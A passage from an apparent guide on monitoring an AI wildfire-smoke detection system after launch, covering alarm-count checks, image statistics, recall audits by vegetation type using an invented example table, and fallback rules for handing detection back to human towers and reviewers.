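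In California, the people who check alarms keep false positives low and help train the system, according to OPB's *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (2026). But new training examples that come only from alarms leave out every fire the detector missed, so the team should add those fires from independent records.

Alarm counts are the easiest thing to monitor. The team can compare each camera's daily count with its counts from the same season during the trial. A sudden rise may mean fog, dust or a fault. A week without alarms also needs checking, since a camera with a dirty lens may raise none.

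Simple image statistics can reveal some faults before a fire occurs. Falling sharpness suggests dirt or condensation, and a shifted horizon means the camera has moved. The team can also track the detector's scores on smoke-free images and how much new images differ from those in the trial, because a drought, a plantation harvest or a large burn can change the vegetation in view even when the camera hasn't moved. These measures can't show whether recall has fallen.

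For that, the team needs regular audits against fire records, with separate results for each vegetation type. Here is an invented audit after one season:

| Vegetation | Fires in view | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Eucalypt forest | 24 | 23 |
| Pine plantation | 10 | 10 |
| Grassland | 8 | 4 |

Overall recall is 88 per cent, but that figure doesn't show the failure on grassland. The model detected all ten plantation fires, but with so few fires, the true miss rate there could still be as high as 26 per cent.

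### When people should take over

The agency should write its fallback rules before launch and keep enough trained people to carry them out. Matthews and colleagues concluded in 2010 that cameras could not replace staffed towers. Detectors are much better now, but the agency should still keep its towers open until the trial ends so that it can return to them if the model performs poorly.

The agency can base its rule for missed fires on the miss rate it accepted in the trial. If that rate is 10 per cent, three or more misses in ten fires would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time, and four or more about 1.3 per cent. The agency could investigate after three misses and return to human detection after four. The other limits below would also come from the trial.

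| Event | What people do | When the detector resumes |
|---|---|---|
| A camera fails or moves | Watch the area from a tower, another camera or an aircraft | After a check of the view and of test images |
| Fog or smoke hides the landscape | Treat the area as uncovered and send patrols if the fire danger is high | When known landmarks are visible again |
| Alarms exceed what reviewers can check | Call in more reviewers and watch the highest-risk areas directly | When the backlog has cleared |
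| Four of the last ten fires missed | Return to human detection for that vegetation type | After a new test on fires not used for the repair |
| A new model version arrives | Keep the old version in charge and run the new one in shadow | After setting and testing a new threshold |

Raising the threshold during a flood of alarms can cause the system to miss a real fire on the day when fires are most likely. If the agency allows it, the rules should specify who may do so and for how long, and require someone to watch the live images while the threshold is raised.
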